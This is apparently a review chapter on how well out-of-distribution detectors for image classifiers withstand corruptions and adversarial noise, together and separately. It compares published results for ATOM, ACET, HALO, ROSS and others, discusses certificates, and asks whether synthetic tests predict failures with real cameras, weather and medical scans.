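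A tester could separate these explanations by recording each picture's score after corruption alone, after noise alone, and after both. If noise lowers the score by about the same amount with and without corruption, the lost margin explains the jump. If noise lowers it much more after corruption, either the detector has become more sensitive or the search has started working. Running a search that doesn't need gradients from the clean picture would help distinguish the last two. Chen and colleagues published only miss rates and AUROCs, which aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

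### An interaction without an attacker

Two ordinary changes can also do far more damage together than separately. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier trained on Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's stored files, which have the same noise plus light JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

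The noise alone caused 43% errors. The benchmark's separate JPEG corruption, which compresses pictures much more heavily, caused 36% on average. Even if no picture were in both groups of errors, the classifier should still have been right on about 21% of pictures, but it was right on only 10% when noise and the lighter compression were combined. The compression wasn't designed to fool the network, so this kind of interaction doesn't require an attacker, although this example concerns a classifier's labels and not a detector's score.

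### When adding corruption seems to help the detector

Some of Chen and colleagues' results seem contradictory. When they trained a version of ATOM on randomly chosen outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its miss rate rose from 44.3% under noise to 65.2% under the combined attack, but its AUROC improved from 68.6% to 72.6%.

Both can be true because the AUROC also depends on how far the pictures go past the threshold. We can roughly estimate from the two figures that the average accepted picture looked less familiar than about a third of the real CIFAR-10 pictures under noise alone, and less familiar than about 60% of them under the combined attack. The combined attack got more pictures past the threshold, but many of them passed it only narrowly.

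The better AUROC doesn't mean that the detector is stronger. It reflects the greedy search, which never tries noise on the clean picture.

### How much weight the results can bear

Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with fixed random seeds. The SVHN jump is far too large to be an accident of one run, and it also appears on another network. Small differences, such as the 0.3 points that noise adds on CIFAR-100, are less reliable. Even large figures can depend on the network. On CIFAR-10, for example, ACET's combined miss rate was 96.9% with the DenseNet and 56.1% with the WideResNet.

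All the images are 32 by 32 pixels, and both networks are older designs than the vision transformers in many recent tests. Larger images could move the result either way, because they give adversarial noise more values to change but also contain more detail that could survive a corruption.

The tests alter only unfamiliar images, so a detector could do well by rejecting anything blurred or snowy, including blurred and snowy pictures of known objects. The table doesn't include those false alarms. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen and colleagues had attacked familiar images too, with noise that pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes. A tester could apply the same attack to familiar images after corrupting them.

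### Turning and recolouring the picture

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and searched for the version of each out-of-distribution image that a detector scores as most in-distribution. Their affine attack combines rotation of up to 45°, a shift of up to 10 pixels each way, scaling and shear. Their colour attack adjusts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The search takes 2,000 random steps per image and uses only the detector's scores.

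The table gives AUROC in percent, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. GOOD and CEDA are two more detectors trained to resist noise.

| Detector | Clean | Noise | Affine | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 |
| CEDA | 98.7 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 91.2 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 |
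| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 |

ACET withstands the noise quite well but falls to 75.3% under affine changes, about the same as Outlier Exposure, which has no noise training. CSI is weak against the noise but withstands affine and colour changes, and Yoon and colleagues suggest this is because it trained on similar changes. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of faces, CEDA fell from 98.1% to 34.3% under affine changes, so it usually rated the altered faces as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 pictures.

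The attacks in these columns aren't equal in size. The noise budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5/255, while rotating an image by 45° is a large change, even though it still shows a house number. ATOM's results barely changed under the noise search, which didn't use gradients. This is slight evidence against the idea that ATOM only blocks gradient searches, though the test used a smaller budget and a different in-distribution dataset from the one that produced the SVHN jump.

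### Classifiers under shift and noise

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of distribution shift and adversarial noise together, and it covers classifiers. It attacked 706 of them, nearly all trained to resist adversarial noise, on shifted images of the known classes. The shifts include the 15 standard corruptions at five severities, so much of the test adds adversarial noise to corrupted images.

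The share of attacked images that the models still classified correctly fell by an average of 18 to 31 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of noise. This range also includes tests with unfamiliar kinds of attack on unshifted images. For shifted images alone, the average drops were 18 and 20 points for two groups of CIFAR-10 classifiers and 27 points for ImageNet.

The classifier that ranked first under noise got 93.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, 76.0% of shifted ones, 70.8% of noisy ones and 44.5% of those with both. Its error rate under both was 55.5%, close to the 53.2% sum of its error rates under shift and noise separately, so the two harms roughly add up, very unlike the SVHN jump. The comparison is approximate because some shifted sets contain new photographs instead of altered copies. A classifier trained to handle corruption instead of noise got 83.5% of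 shifted pictures right, but only 0.5% once the attack added noise.

For most shifts, the results with and without the shift lie close to a straight line, so a classifier's score under noise predicts fairly well how it will do under shift and noise. This weakens the case for always running a combined test, at least for classifiers. One exception is a classifier that lost 46 points when the shift was Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd to 57th in the overall ranking. For noise, fog and contrast, the line also fits less well when the weaker classifiers are left out. This may partly explain why Hsiung and colleagues found so little agreement between rankings when they compared only ten leading classifiers.

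If this linear trend continued, a CIFAR-10 classifier with perfect resistance to noise on ordinary images would reach only about 66% on shifted images, and an ImageNet classifier 43%. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), checks this forecast and concludes that existing methods are unlikely to do well under shift.

### Few combined tests of detectors since

Few researchers have repeated the combined test on newer detectors. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test detectors against only corruption or only adversarial noise, or against each separately. Stoica and colleagues leave real-world corruptions to future work. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* applies its noise attacks to uncorrupted pictures, as do Gursoy and Mansard. Kozyra and Reinert treat corruptions and adversarial noise as two different shifts, while Lee, Yang and colleagues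 test corruption without an attacker.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) comes closer to a combined attack. It studies a score based on whether a classifier's label stays the same when the picture is rotated, blurred or recoloured. It again tests corruptions and noise separately, but one attack searches for noise that causes a wrong label and keeps that label stable under rotation, blurring and recolouring. The attack therefore has to work under visible changes, although it submits a picture with only noise added.

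Testing combined attacks on small images is practical, since Chen and colleagues' tests took only hours. Without such a test, a newer detector's good results on separate attacks don't show whether it would behave like the ATOM version that missed 7% under the combined attack or the one that missed 96%.

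## Can detectors be built to withstand these tests?

Changing the training outliers was enough to stop ATOM from collapsing on house numbers under the combined attack. Most attempts to build a more robust detector focus on which images to train it on and where to add noise. Others prove a limit on the effect of noise, or change the score without changing the network.

### Adding noise to the outliers

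ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training) builds on Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class equal probability when it sees an outlier. ACET demands the same for the worst noisy version of the outlier that a short search can find:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Omega_\varepsilon(x')} \ell\big(f(x'+\delta),\, \mathcal{U}\big)\Big]$$

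The first term is the ordinary training loss on familiar images *x* with labels *y*. In the second term, *x'* is an outlier, and its target 𝒰 gives every class equal probability. The loss ℓ grows as the network's output moves away from its target, and λ sets the weight of the outlier term.

ACET originally used images of random noise as outliers. Chen and colleagues instead trained it with outliers from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, to compare it fairly with ATOM. They attacked half of the outliers in each batch with five PGD steps, so that the detector would learn to reject both clean and attacked outliers.

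### Choosing outliers worth training on

ATOM adds an extra class, number *K* + 1, for "none of these". Its unfamiliarity score is the probability of that class, and its training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Omega_\varepsilon(x')} \ell\big(f(x'+\delta),\, K+1\big)\Big]$$

ATOM also selects its outliers. On CIFAR-10, each epoch (one pass through the training images) goes like this:

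1. Draw *N* = 400,000 outliers at random.
2. Score them with the current network and sort them, with the most familiar-looking first. These are the hardest.
3. Skip the first *qN* and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on these together with the familiar images, adding noise to half of each batch.

Without the selection, the network soon gave most outliers scores near 1, so they had little left to teach it.

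The parameter *q* sets how hard the chosen outliers are. The network trains on the hardest quarter when *q* = 0 and the easiest quarter when *q* = 0.75. At *q* = 0.125, it skips the hardest 50,000 images and trains on the next 100,000.

Skipping the hardest outliers can help because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled parts of Tiny Images, and some pictures of CIFAR's classes remained even after Chen and colleagues removed the exact copies. A leftover truck is about the hardest "outlier" for a detector trained to recognise trucks, and training it to reject trucks does harm. On a held-out part of Tiny Images, the best *q* was 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. It was 0 for house numbers (SVHN), which hardly overlap with Tiny Images.

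The choice of *q* strongly affects the miss rate. Raising it from 0 to 0.125 cut the miss rate under the combined attack from 66.2% to 38.9% on CIFAR-10, but raised the miss rate under noise from 7.0% to 39.6% on SVHN.

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM with each part removed in turn. When trained with hard outliers but no noise, the CIFAR-10 detector did almost as well as full ATOM on clean images and missed 30.6% under the worst corruption, compared with ATOM's 25.3%, but it missed 99.9% under noise. When trained with noise but randomly chosen outliers, it missed 42.3% under corruption and 44.3% under noise. Resistance to noise therefore depends on training with noise, though hard outliers improve it a great deal. The choice of outliers helped more against corruption than training with noise did.

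Training on the easiest quarter of the outliers gave a combined miss rate of 43.6% on CIFAR-10, far better than the 65.2% for random outliers. This doesn't fit the idea that hard outliers are what matter. The easiest quarter possibly does better because it contains almost no stray truck images, while a random sample contains a few. If so, part of ATOM's gain comes from avoiding bad outliers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the result needs repeating.

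### What a certificate guarantees

A low miss rate under PGD means only that one search failed. A certificate is a proof that no search could succeed within the budget. For an image *x*, the method computes a number *L(x)* that is no higher than the lowest unfamiliarity score noise can produce:

$$L(x) \le \min_{\delta \in \Omega_\varepsilon(x)} S(x+\delta)$$

If *L(x)* is at or above the threshold τ, the detector rejects every noisy version of the image.

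One way to find *L(x)* is to pass ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose a toy score is 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are two pixel values. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.8. If noise can change each pixel by up to 0.03, then *a* is at least 0.57 and *b* is at most 0.43, so the score is at least 0.71. In a deep network the ranges widen from layer to layer, because the calculation assumes that every value can be at its worst at the same time, even when that's impossible. The bound soon becomes useless unless the network is trained to keep it tight. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein train their detector, GOOD, to do this. ProoD, from the same group, joins a certifiable detector to an ordinary classifier so that the guarantee needn't reduce accuracy.

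CCU, an earlier method by Meinke and Hein, has worst-case guarantees for some regions around images of uniform random noise. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CCU missed 3.4% of clean natural images and 99.9% once an attack added noise to them. The proof doesn't cover pictures of streets or house numbers, so this result doesn't contradict it. Chen and colleagues credit GOOD with extending such guarantees to images from other classification tasks.

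A guarantee also covers only the type and size of change it was proved for. A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 doesn't extend to 8/255, nor does one for noise cover rotations. GOOD, for example, did little better than guessing against the shifts and rotations that Yoon and colleagues tested.

### Certifying against a combined attack

The images within the noise budget of a picture form a "ball" around it. (In the L∞ sense the ball is really a box.) A combined attack can reach any image in the 75 balls around the corrupted versions:

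$$A(x) = \bigcup_{c=1}^{75} \big\{c(x) + \delta : \delta \in \Omega_\varepsilon(c(x))\big\}$$

A certificate for the clean picture *x* covers only the ball around it, in which no colour value differs from *x* by more than 8 brightness levels. Most corrupted versions of *x* lie outside this ball. For example, the mildest Gaussian noise for CIFAR-sized images has a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 levels, and it moves about 43% of the colour values by more than 8 levels.

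One much larger ball around the clean picture wouldn't help, because a ball wide enough to contain versions of it with heavy fog or snow would also contain pictures of familiar objects, which the detector has to accept.

Certifying all 75 balls works, because if *L(c(x))* ≥ τ for every corruption *c*, no combined attack of this kind can get the picture accepted. The tester needs 75 bounds per picture, compared with 3,000 gradient steps for the full search. An attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case miss rate, and certificates give an upper limit. If an attack succeeds on 30% of pictures and the tester can certify 55% of all the pictures under all 75 corruptions, the true worst-case miss rate is between 30% and 45%.

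A picture gets the full certificate only if it can be certified under every corruption. Suppose the tester can certify 98% of pictures under each one. If the same 2% fail every time, 98% have the full certificate, but if different pictures fail each time, enough corruptions could leave none with it.

Random corruptions cause a further problem, because a certificate for a noisy picture applies only to that stored file, and running the program again gives a different picture. With the mild noise above, two draws differ by more than 8 levels at about 58% of the colour values, so the second picture is practically certain to be outside the ball certified around the first.

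A tester can certify many random draws and use the results to bound the share that would fail. If 300 draws all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of draws would fail. That is useful for weather, but not against an attacker who can keep drawing until one works. The five severities leave a similar gap, since real fog can fall between levels 3 and 4.

### Protecting familiar images as well

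ACET and ATOM add noise only to outliers, so they don't train a detector on noise that makes familiar images look strange. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, show the problem with a toy model that has two known classes and two groups of outliers on a plane. Training with noise on only the known classes left the outliers unprotected, training with noise on only the outliers left the known classes unprotected, and training with noise on both protected both.

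HALO's training therefore has one loss for familiar images and one for outliers:

$$\ell_{\text{familiar}} = \ell(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, \ell(f(\tilde x), \tilde y)$$

$$\ell_{\text{outlier}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), \mathcal{U}\big) + \beta \max_{\delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term in each line trains the model to give the right answer on clean images, and the second penalises any change in its answer when noise is added.

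The third term on the first line, the "helper", is meant to protect accuracy. Networks trained on noise tend to keep the same prediction even when the noise is well beyond the budget, which makes them worse at telling clean images apart. The helper image x̃ = *x* + 2δ has twice the noise, and its label ỹ is the one an ordinary network assigns to *x* + δ. Training on this pair allows HALO's prediction to change once the noise exceeds the budget.

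Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO and several earlier detectors with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

| Detector | No noise | Noise on familiar | Noise on unfamiliar | Noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
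| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

HALO did best overall in every noisy condition, though ATD beat it on handwritten digits, one of the six datasets. But on clean images, HALO scored more than five points lower than ATOM.

HALO's result doesn't seem to come from a weak search. When noise was added to unfamiliar images, raising the number of search steps from 5 to 120 lowered HALO's AUROC only from 80.2% to 79.6%. Noise made for another detector and a search without gradients both did less damage than PGD. But these experiments tested only noise. The ATOM version that collapsed on SVHN had also held up under a longer noise search, so HALO's results can't be used to predict the effect of corruption and noise together.

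### Where the outliers come from

HALO still needs outlier images, as do ACET and ATOM. Much of the older work used 80 Million Tiny Images for this, but that dataset has since been withdrawn, so it is a poor choice for new detectors.

Replacement outliers can work better than the originals. When Chen and colleagues switched to small random crops of ImageNet pictures, ATOM's combined miss rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.9% to 18.4%, although its clean miss rate rose from 1.7% to 4.1%. ACET improved even more on SVHN, where its combined miss rate fell from 99.9% to 30.6%. Replacing ACET with ATOM while keeping the old outliers had lowered the rate only to 96.3%.

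ATOM did much worse in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, where it was trained with photographs of food as outliers and missed 23.6% of *clean* unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10. The network and some of the test images had also changed, so the food photographs may not account for the whole difference.

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) replaced the Tiny ImageNet pictures that ALOE and ATD had used as outliers in training with house numbers, handwritten digits or plain noise. Both detectors became clearly worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that outliers should be varied and close to the familiar images without showing the same thing.

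They support this with a model in which each group of images follows a normal distribution. In one dimension, let familiar images centre on 0 and the unfamiliar test images on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let the attack's noise move an image by 0.5. A classifier trained on outliers centred on 4 puts its boundary at 2 and misses 6.7% of attacked unfamiliar images. If the training outliers centre on 6 instead, the boundary moves to 3 and the classifier misses 30.9%.

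This argument is weaker than it looks for detectors, because moving the boundary from 2 to 3 also cuts false alarms from 6.7% to 0.6%. A tester who holds the false alarm rate constant would move the boundary back. In this model, the AUROC depends on the direction of the training outliers, not their distance. The model still supports using varied outliers, because they cover more directions, but it doesn't explain why distant outliers hurt ALOE and ATD.

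RODEO generates its own outliers. For a class such as "screw", it looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail", and adds phrases such as "broken screw". A diffusion model then redraws a real picture of a screw, while CLIP steers the result towards the new words. Filters remove words and pictures that are too close to the original class. The detector trains on the real and generated pictures, with adversarial noise added.

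Mirzaei and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 50 points over earlier methods under attack, and competitive results without an attack. The attacks they name (PGD with 1,000 steps, AutoAttack and an adaptive version of AutoAttack) all search for noise to add to the image. RODEO needs class names and two large pretrained models instead of a suitable outlier collection. It also trains the detector to reject a broken screw, although whether detectors should reject degraded familiar objects is disputed.

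### Training without outliers

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense* introduces SaGD, which uses no outliers. It trains a network to group the familiar classes tightly in two curved feature spaces at once. During training, it adds noise from an attack called Jitter and steers the network towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss. An image's unfamiliarity score is its distance in feature space to one of the nearest training images.

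At a 5% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, SaGD missed 27.7% of unfamiliar images, averaged over one clean test and five kinds of noise at 8/255. ATD missed 42.6% and the food-trained ATOM missed 56.1%. Most of SaGD's gain comes from its noise training, Jitter. The same network missed 69.1% with neither Jitter nor the weight-smoothing step, 73.4% with smoothing alone, and 32.4% with Jitter alone.

SaGD's results call for caution because the attacks are standard ones for fooling classifiers, and the paper doesn't describe any that follow the gradient of SaGD's own distance score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD missed fewer images under PGD (48.3%) than on clean ones (50.9%), which would be unlikely if the attack targeted the detector. SaGD also seems sensitive to how it is trained. A version trained on PGD noise instead of Jitter missed 86.6% of clean unfamiliar images.

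Like HALO's, SaGD's tests don't include corruptions.

### Adding noise when the detector runs

Retraining isn't always possible, and two recent methods work on a network that is already trained. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that small changes to an image lower the network's confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their method, PRO, uses this difference by, in effect, attacking each image before scoring it. It takes a few gradient steps that reduce confidence and keeps the lowest value it finds.

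PRO works best on a network that already resists noise, because such a network stays confident about familiar images. With the GEN score on CIFAR-10, PRO cut the miss rate on clean images from 41.0% to 29.6% for an ordinary network and from 42.9% to 19.8% for a robust one.

PRO was designed to improve ordinary detection and gives limited protection against an attacker. When Stoica and colleagues attacked unfamiliar images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PRO with GEN missed 79.2% of them at an attack strength of 2/255 and 99.8% at 8/255.

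Their own detector, ROSS, uses random noise instead of gradient steps. It combines the median *m* of the noisy copies' familiarity scores with their typical distance *d* from that median, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. The final familiarity score is

$$\min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\Big)$$

where *t* is the median score that 95% of familiar images exceed. Suppose *t* = 0.80 and λ = 0.05. An image with *m* = 0.90 and steady scores (*d* = 0.05) gets 0.80 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.00. One with the same median and *d* = 0.20 gets 0.925. An image with *m* = 0.70 gets 0.70 however steady it is, because some very strange images also have steady scores.

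The bonus never moves an image across *t*. If the cut-off is exactly *t*, ROSS accepts the same images as the plain median. On CIFAR-100 the two miss rates are almost equal, at 69.5% and 69.4%. On CIFAR-10 ROSS missed 45.8% and the median 53.8%, which can only happen if *t*, which comes from held-out images, was below the cut-off for the test images.

The amount of random noise sets a trade-off between performance on clean images and performance on attacked ones. The table shows Stoica and colleagues' results for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, as AUROC in percent. The attacks are designed to make the detector accept unfamiliar images.

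| Standard deviation of the added noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 (their choice) | 84.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

Their choice is a reasonable compromise when judged by AUROC, but the miss rates are high. At a 5% false alarm rate, ROSS missed 58.8% of unfamiliar images with perturbations of 2/255 and 88.1% with perturbations of 8/255. The ROSS paper leaves image corruptions to future work.

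Median smoothing can in principle give a certificate too. If an attack moves the image by a straight-line distance *r* and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the median score after the attack cannot exceed the Φ(*r*/σ) quantile of the scores before it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *r* = σ that is the 84th percentile, which a tester could estimate. But an attack that changes every value of a CIFAR image by 2/255 gives *r* = 0.43. With σ = 0.1, only about one noisy copy in 145,000 exceeds the relevant quantile, so 25 copies are too few to estimate it. Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical resistance.

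### What the protection costs

Chen and colleagues report training times on one graphics card and the accuracy of each classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images before the detector rejects any of them.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.5 | 94.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 5 | 94.8 |
| CCU | 6.7 | 94.9 |
| ACET | 17 | 91.5 |
| ATOM | 21 | 95.2 |

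ATOM takes more than eight times as long to train as an ordinary classifier, but it does not reduce accuracy, probably because it adds no noise to the familiar images during training. For the same reason, it fails when familiar images carry noise. HALO allows a compromise through its parameter β. A smaller β improves accuracy and detection on clean images but gives less protection when both familiar and unfamiliar images carry noise.

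ROSS does its extra computation when the detector is used instead of during training. It runs the network on 25 copies of each image, but a graphics card can process them together, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. A small processor in a car or camera may not have the capacity to do this.

Longer training has not yet made detectors robust on harder problems. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared several detectors, including HALO, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set. None had an AUROC above 50% when both familiar and unfamiliar images contained noise. They found that the larger number of classes doesn't fully explain the drop.

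## Do the results predict failures in real use?

Most of the corruption and attack tests used images altered by a program. The results apply to real cameras only if real changes affect detectors in a similar way. Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly for classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The conditions included 38 types of corruption, adversarial noise, and seven datasets of unmodified images, such as new photographs and video frames.

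A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, which can look like robustness. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary classifiers. For any accuracy on the standard test set, β gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted one. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

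Suppose ordinary classifiers that get 80% of standard images right usually get 68% of shifted images right. A classifier that gets 80% of standard images and 71% of shifted images right then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Robustness to synthetic changes hardly carried over to ImageNet-V2, the new collection of photographs of the known classes. Effective robustness there had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial noise. But ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs, so it is a poor test of whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog. Taori and colleagues also point out that they averaged over many corruptions, and robustness to a specific corruption could still predict robustness to a specific natural change.

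Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, matched the two kinds of test more closely. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene and compared each one's results on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night with its results on clear photographs that a program had corrupted at severity 3.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
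|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The brightness corruption predicted results at night only weakly, which is less surprising because it makes pictures lighter.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues did not remove the effect of general accuracy, so part of the 0.759 may just reflect that good networks do well on everything. The figure can still help an engineer choose between two networks, but it doesn't show that training against corruptions will help on the road. Neither study tested out-of-distribution detectors.

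### Detectors and a real camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested detectors on changes that a camera makes to an image. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lights on and off, using many combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

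Training on digital distortions did not improve a classifier's accuracy on these photographs. When Baek and colleagues added two strong distortion methods to the training of a ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on the camera photographs. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the training images with camera photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

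Of the five detectors compared under the failure-detection rule, ViM was the best on new classes. But softmax confidence, ODIN and ReAct consistently did better than ViM and ASH on the camera photographs. ViM's familiarity scores for the photographs even rose as the classifier's accuracy approached zero, so it would accept many of the photographs that the classifier was most likely to get wrong.

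Unlike most objects in photographs, a screen gives off its own light, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) used printed pictures for a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the new test set has 192,000 photographs under six lighting conditions, compared with two in the original. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* also uses out-of-distribution detectors to measure image quality, so misleading photographs could affect that measure as well as the comparison of classifiers.

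Print size can also affect accuracy. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways. With automatic exposure and the same camera position and lens, classifiers averaged 53.9% accuracy when most prints were about 2 cm wide and 86.3% when the prints were about 13 cm wide. They averaged 28.4% on the released photographs of those 20 pictures.

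The print set-up also affected which method scored higher. Lens, which picks the exposure at which the classifier is most confident, scored 49.0% on the released photographs, far above automatic exposure. In all four new set-ups, automatic exposure scored slightly higher than Lens. It also scored higher in a test with four real objects, by 62.5% to 51.4%. Twenty pictures and four objects are too few to settle which method is better, but the print-size result is a good reason to try more than one set-up before trusting a camera benchmark.

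### Real weather

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a detector of poor image quality for networks that locate objects in pictures. During training, the detector learns to give similar features to different pictures with the same distortions. It then measures how far a new picture's features are from the average for clean pictures.

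On everyday photographs with software-generated corruptions, the new detector's AUROC was 88.6% at severity 1 and 97.1% at severity 5. Versions of Mahalanobis distance and ViM that used the same locating network reached about 75% at severity 5. On real heavy snow, rain and dense fog, the new detector's AUROC was between 64.2% and 91.0%, depending on the weather and dataset. Adding synthetic weather to its training raised all of these real-weather scores, to between 71.9% and 97.3%.

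Training on synthetic weather was useful, even though the synthetic test overestimated performance in some real conditions. The comparison isn't exact, because the corruption test uses clean and damaged versions of the same scenes, while the real bad-weather photographs show different scenes from the clear ones. The severity of the real weather also can't be matched to the corruption test's levels of 1 to 5.

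### Hospital images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The familiar images were tissue slides, frames from gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. Some test images kept the same classes but came from another scanner or type of scan, or had surgical smoke in view. Others showed new content, such as unfamiliar instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues wanted detectors to flag both, because hospitals often lack the varied data needed to train a classifier that can handle a new scanner.

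The table shows AUROC in percent for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Slides, new scanner | Surgery, smoke | Surgery, new instruments | Brain, new scanner or scan type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2 | 65.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| ViM | 59.7 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 98.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6 | 56.0 | 76.5 | 96.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 53.4 | 32.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Energy | 54.5 | 32.0 | 40.2 | 33.9 |

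Softmax and energy scored smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones about two-thirds of the time. The classifier also labelled many unfamiliar instruments from another kind of surgery "grasper", with an average softmax confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for its "grasper" labels on familiar images.

ViM beats softmax in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests but loses to it in Baek and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-ES. The two studies use different datasets and different criteria, since the first tests broad detection and the second tests failure detection.

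All-layer Mahalanobis looks close to ideal in three columns, but differences between scanners may explain much of its success. It almost perfectly separated familiar slides from slides of another species' cells, but those slides also came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse when the cell type was new but the scanner and institution were the same. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the detectors on held-out images from the unfamiliar datasets with new content, which a hospital can't do if it doesn't know what unfamiliar images to expect.

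### False alarms when conditions change

AUROC doesn't take into account the detector's threshold, which engineers usually set on clean images. Suppose a car camera records 10,000 images, 10 of them unfamiliar, and fog raises the detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 40%. The detector catches 9 of the 10 unfamiliar images either way, but false alarms rise from about 500 to about 4,000.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
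|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,990 familiar images | about 500 | about 4,000 |
| Unfamiliar images caught | 9 | 9 |
| Alarms for each unfamiliar image caught | about 57 | about 445 |

A modest change in the scores could do this. If familiar scores follow a bell curve, fog only has to raise them by 1.4 standard deviations. If it raises unfamiliar scores by the same amount, the AUROC stays exactly the same. (Some of the 4,000 rejections may prevent errors, if the classifier can't read the foggy images.)

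A detector's threshold can fail even when conditions have not changed. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate across 96 combinations of vision, text and document data. On familiar test data, the actual rate averaged 19.4%. Setting the threshold on held-out test data lowered the rate to 10.0%, so engineers should at least avoid setting thresholds on the training images.

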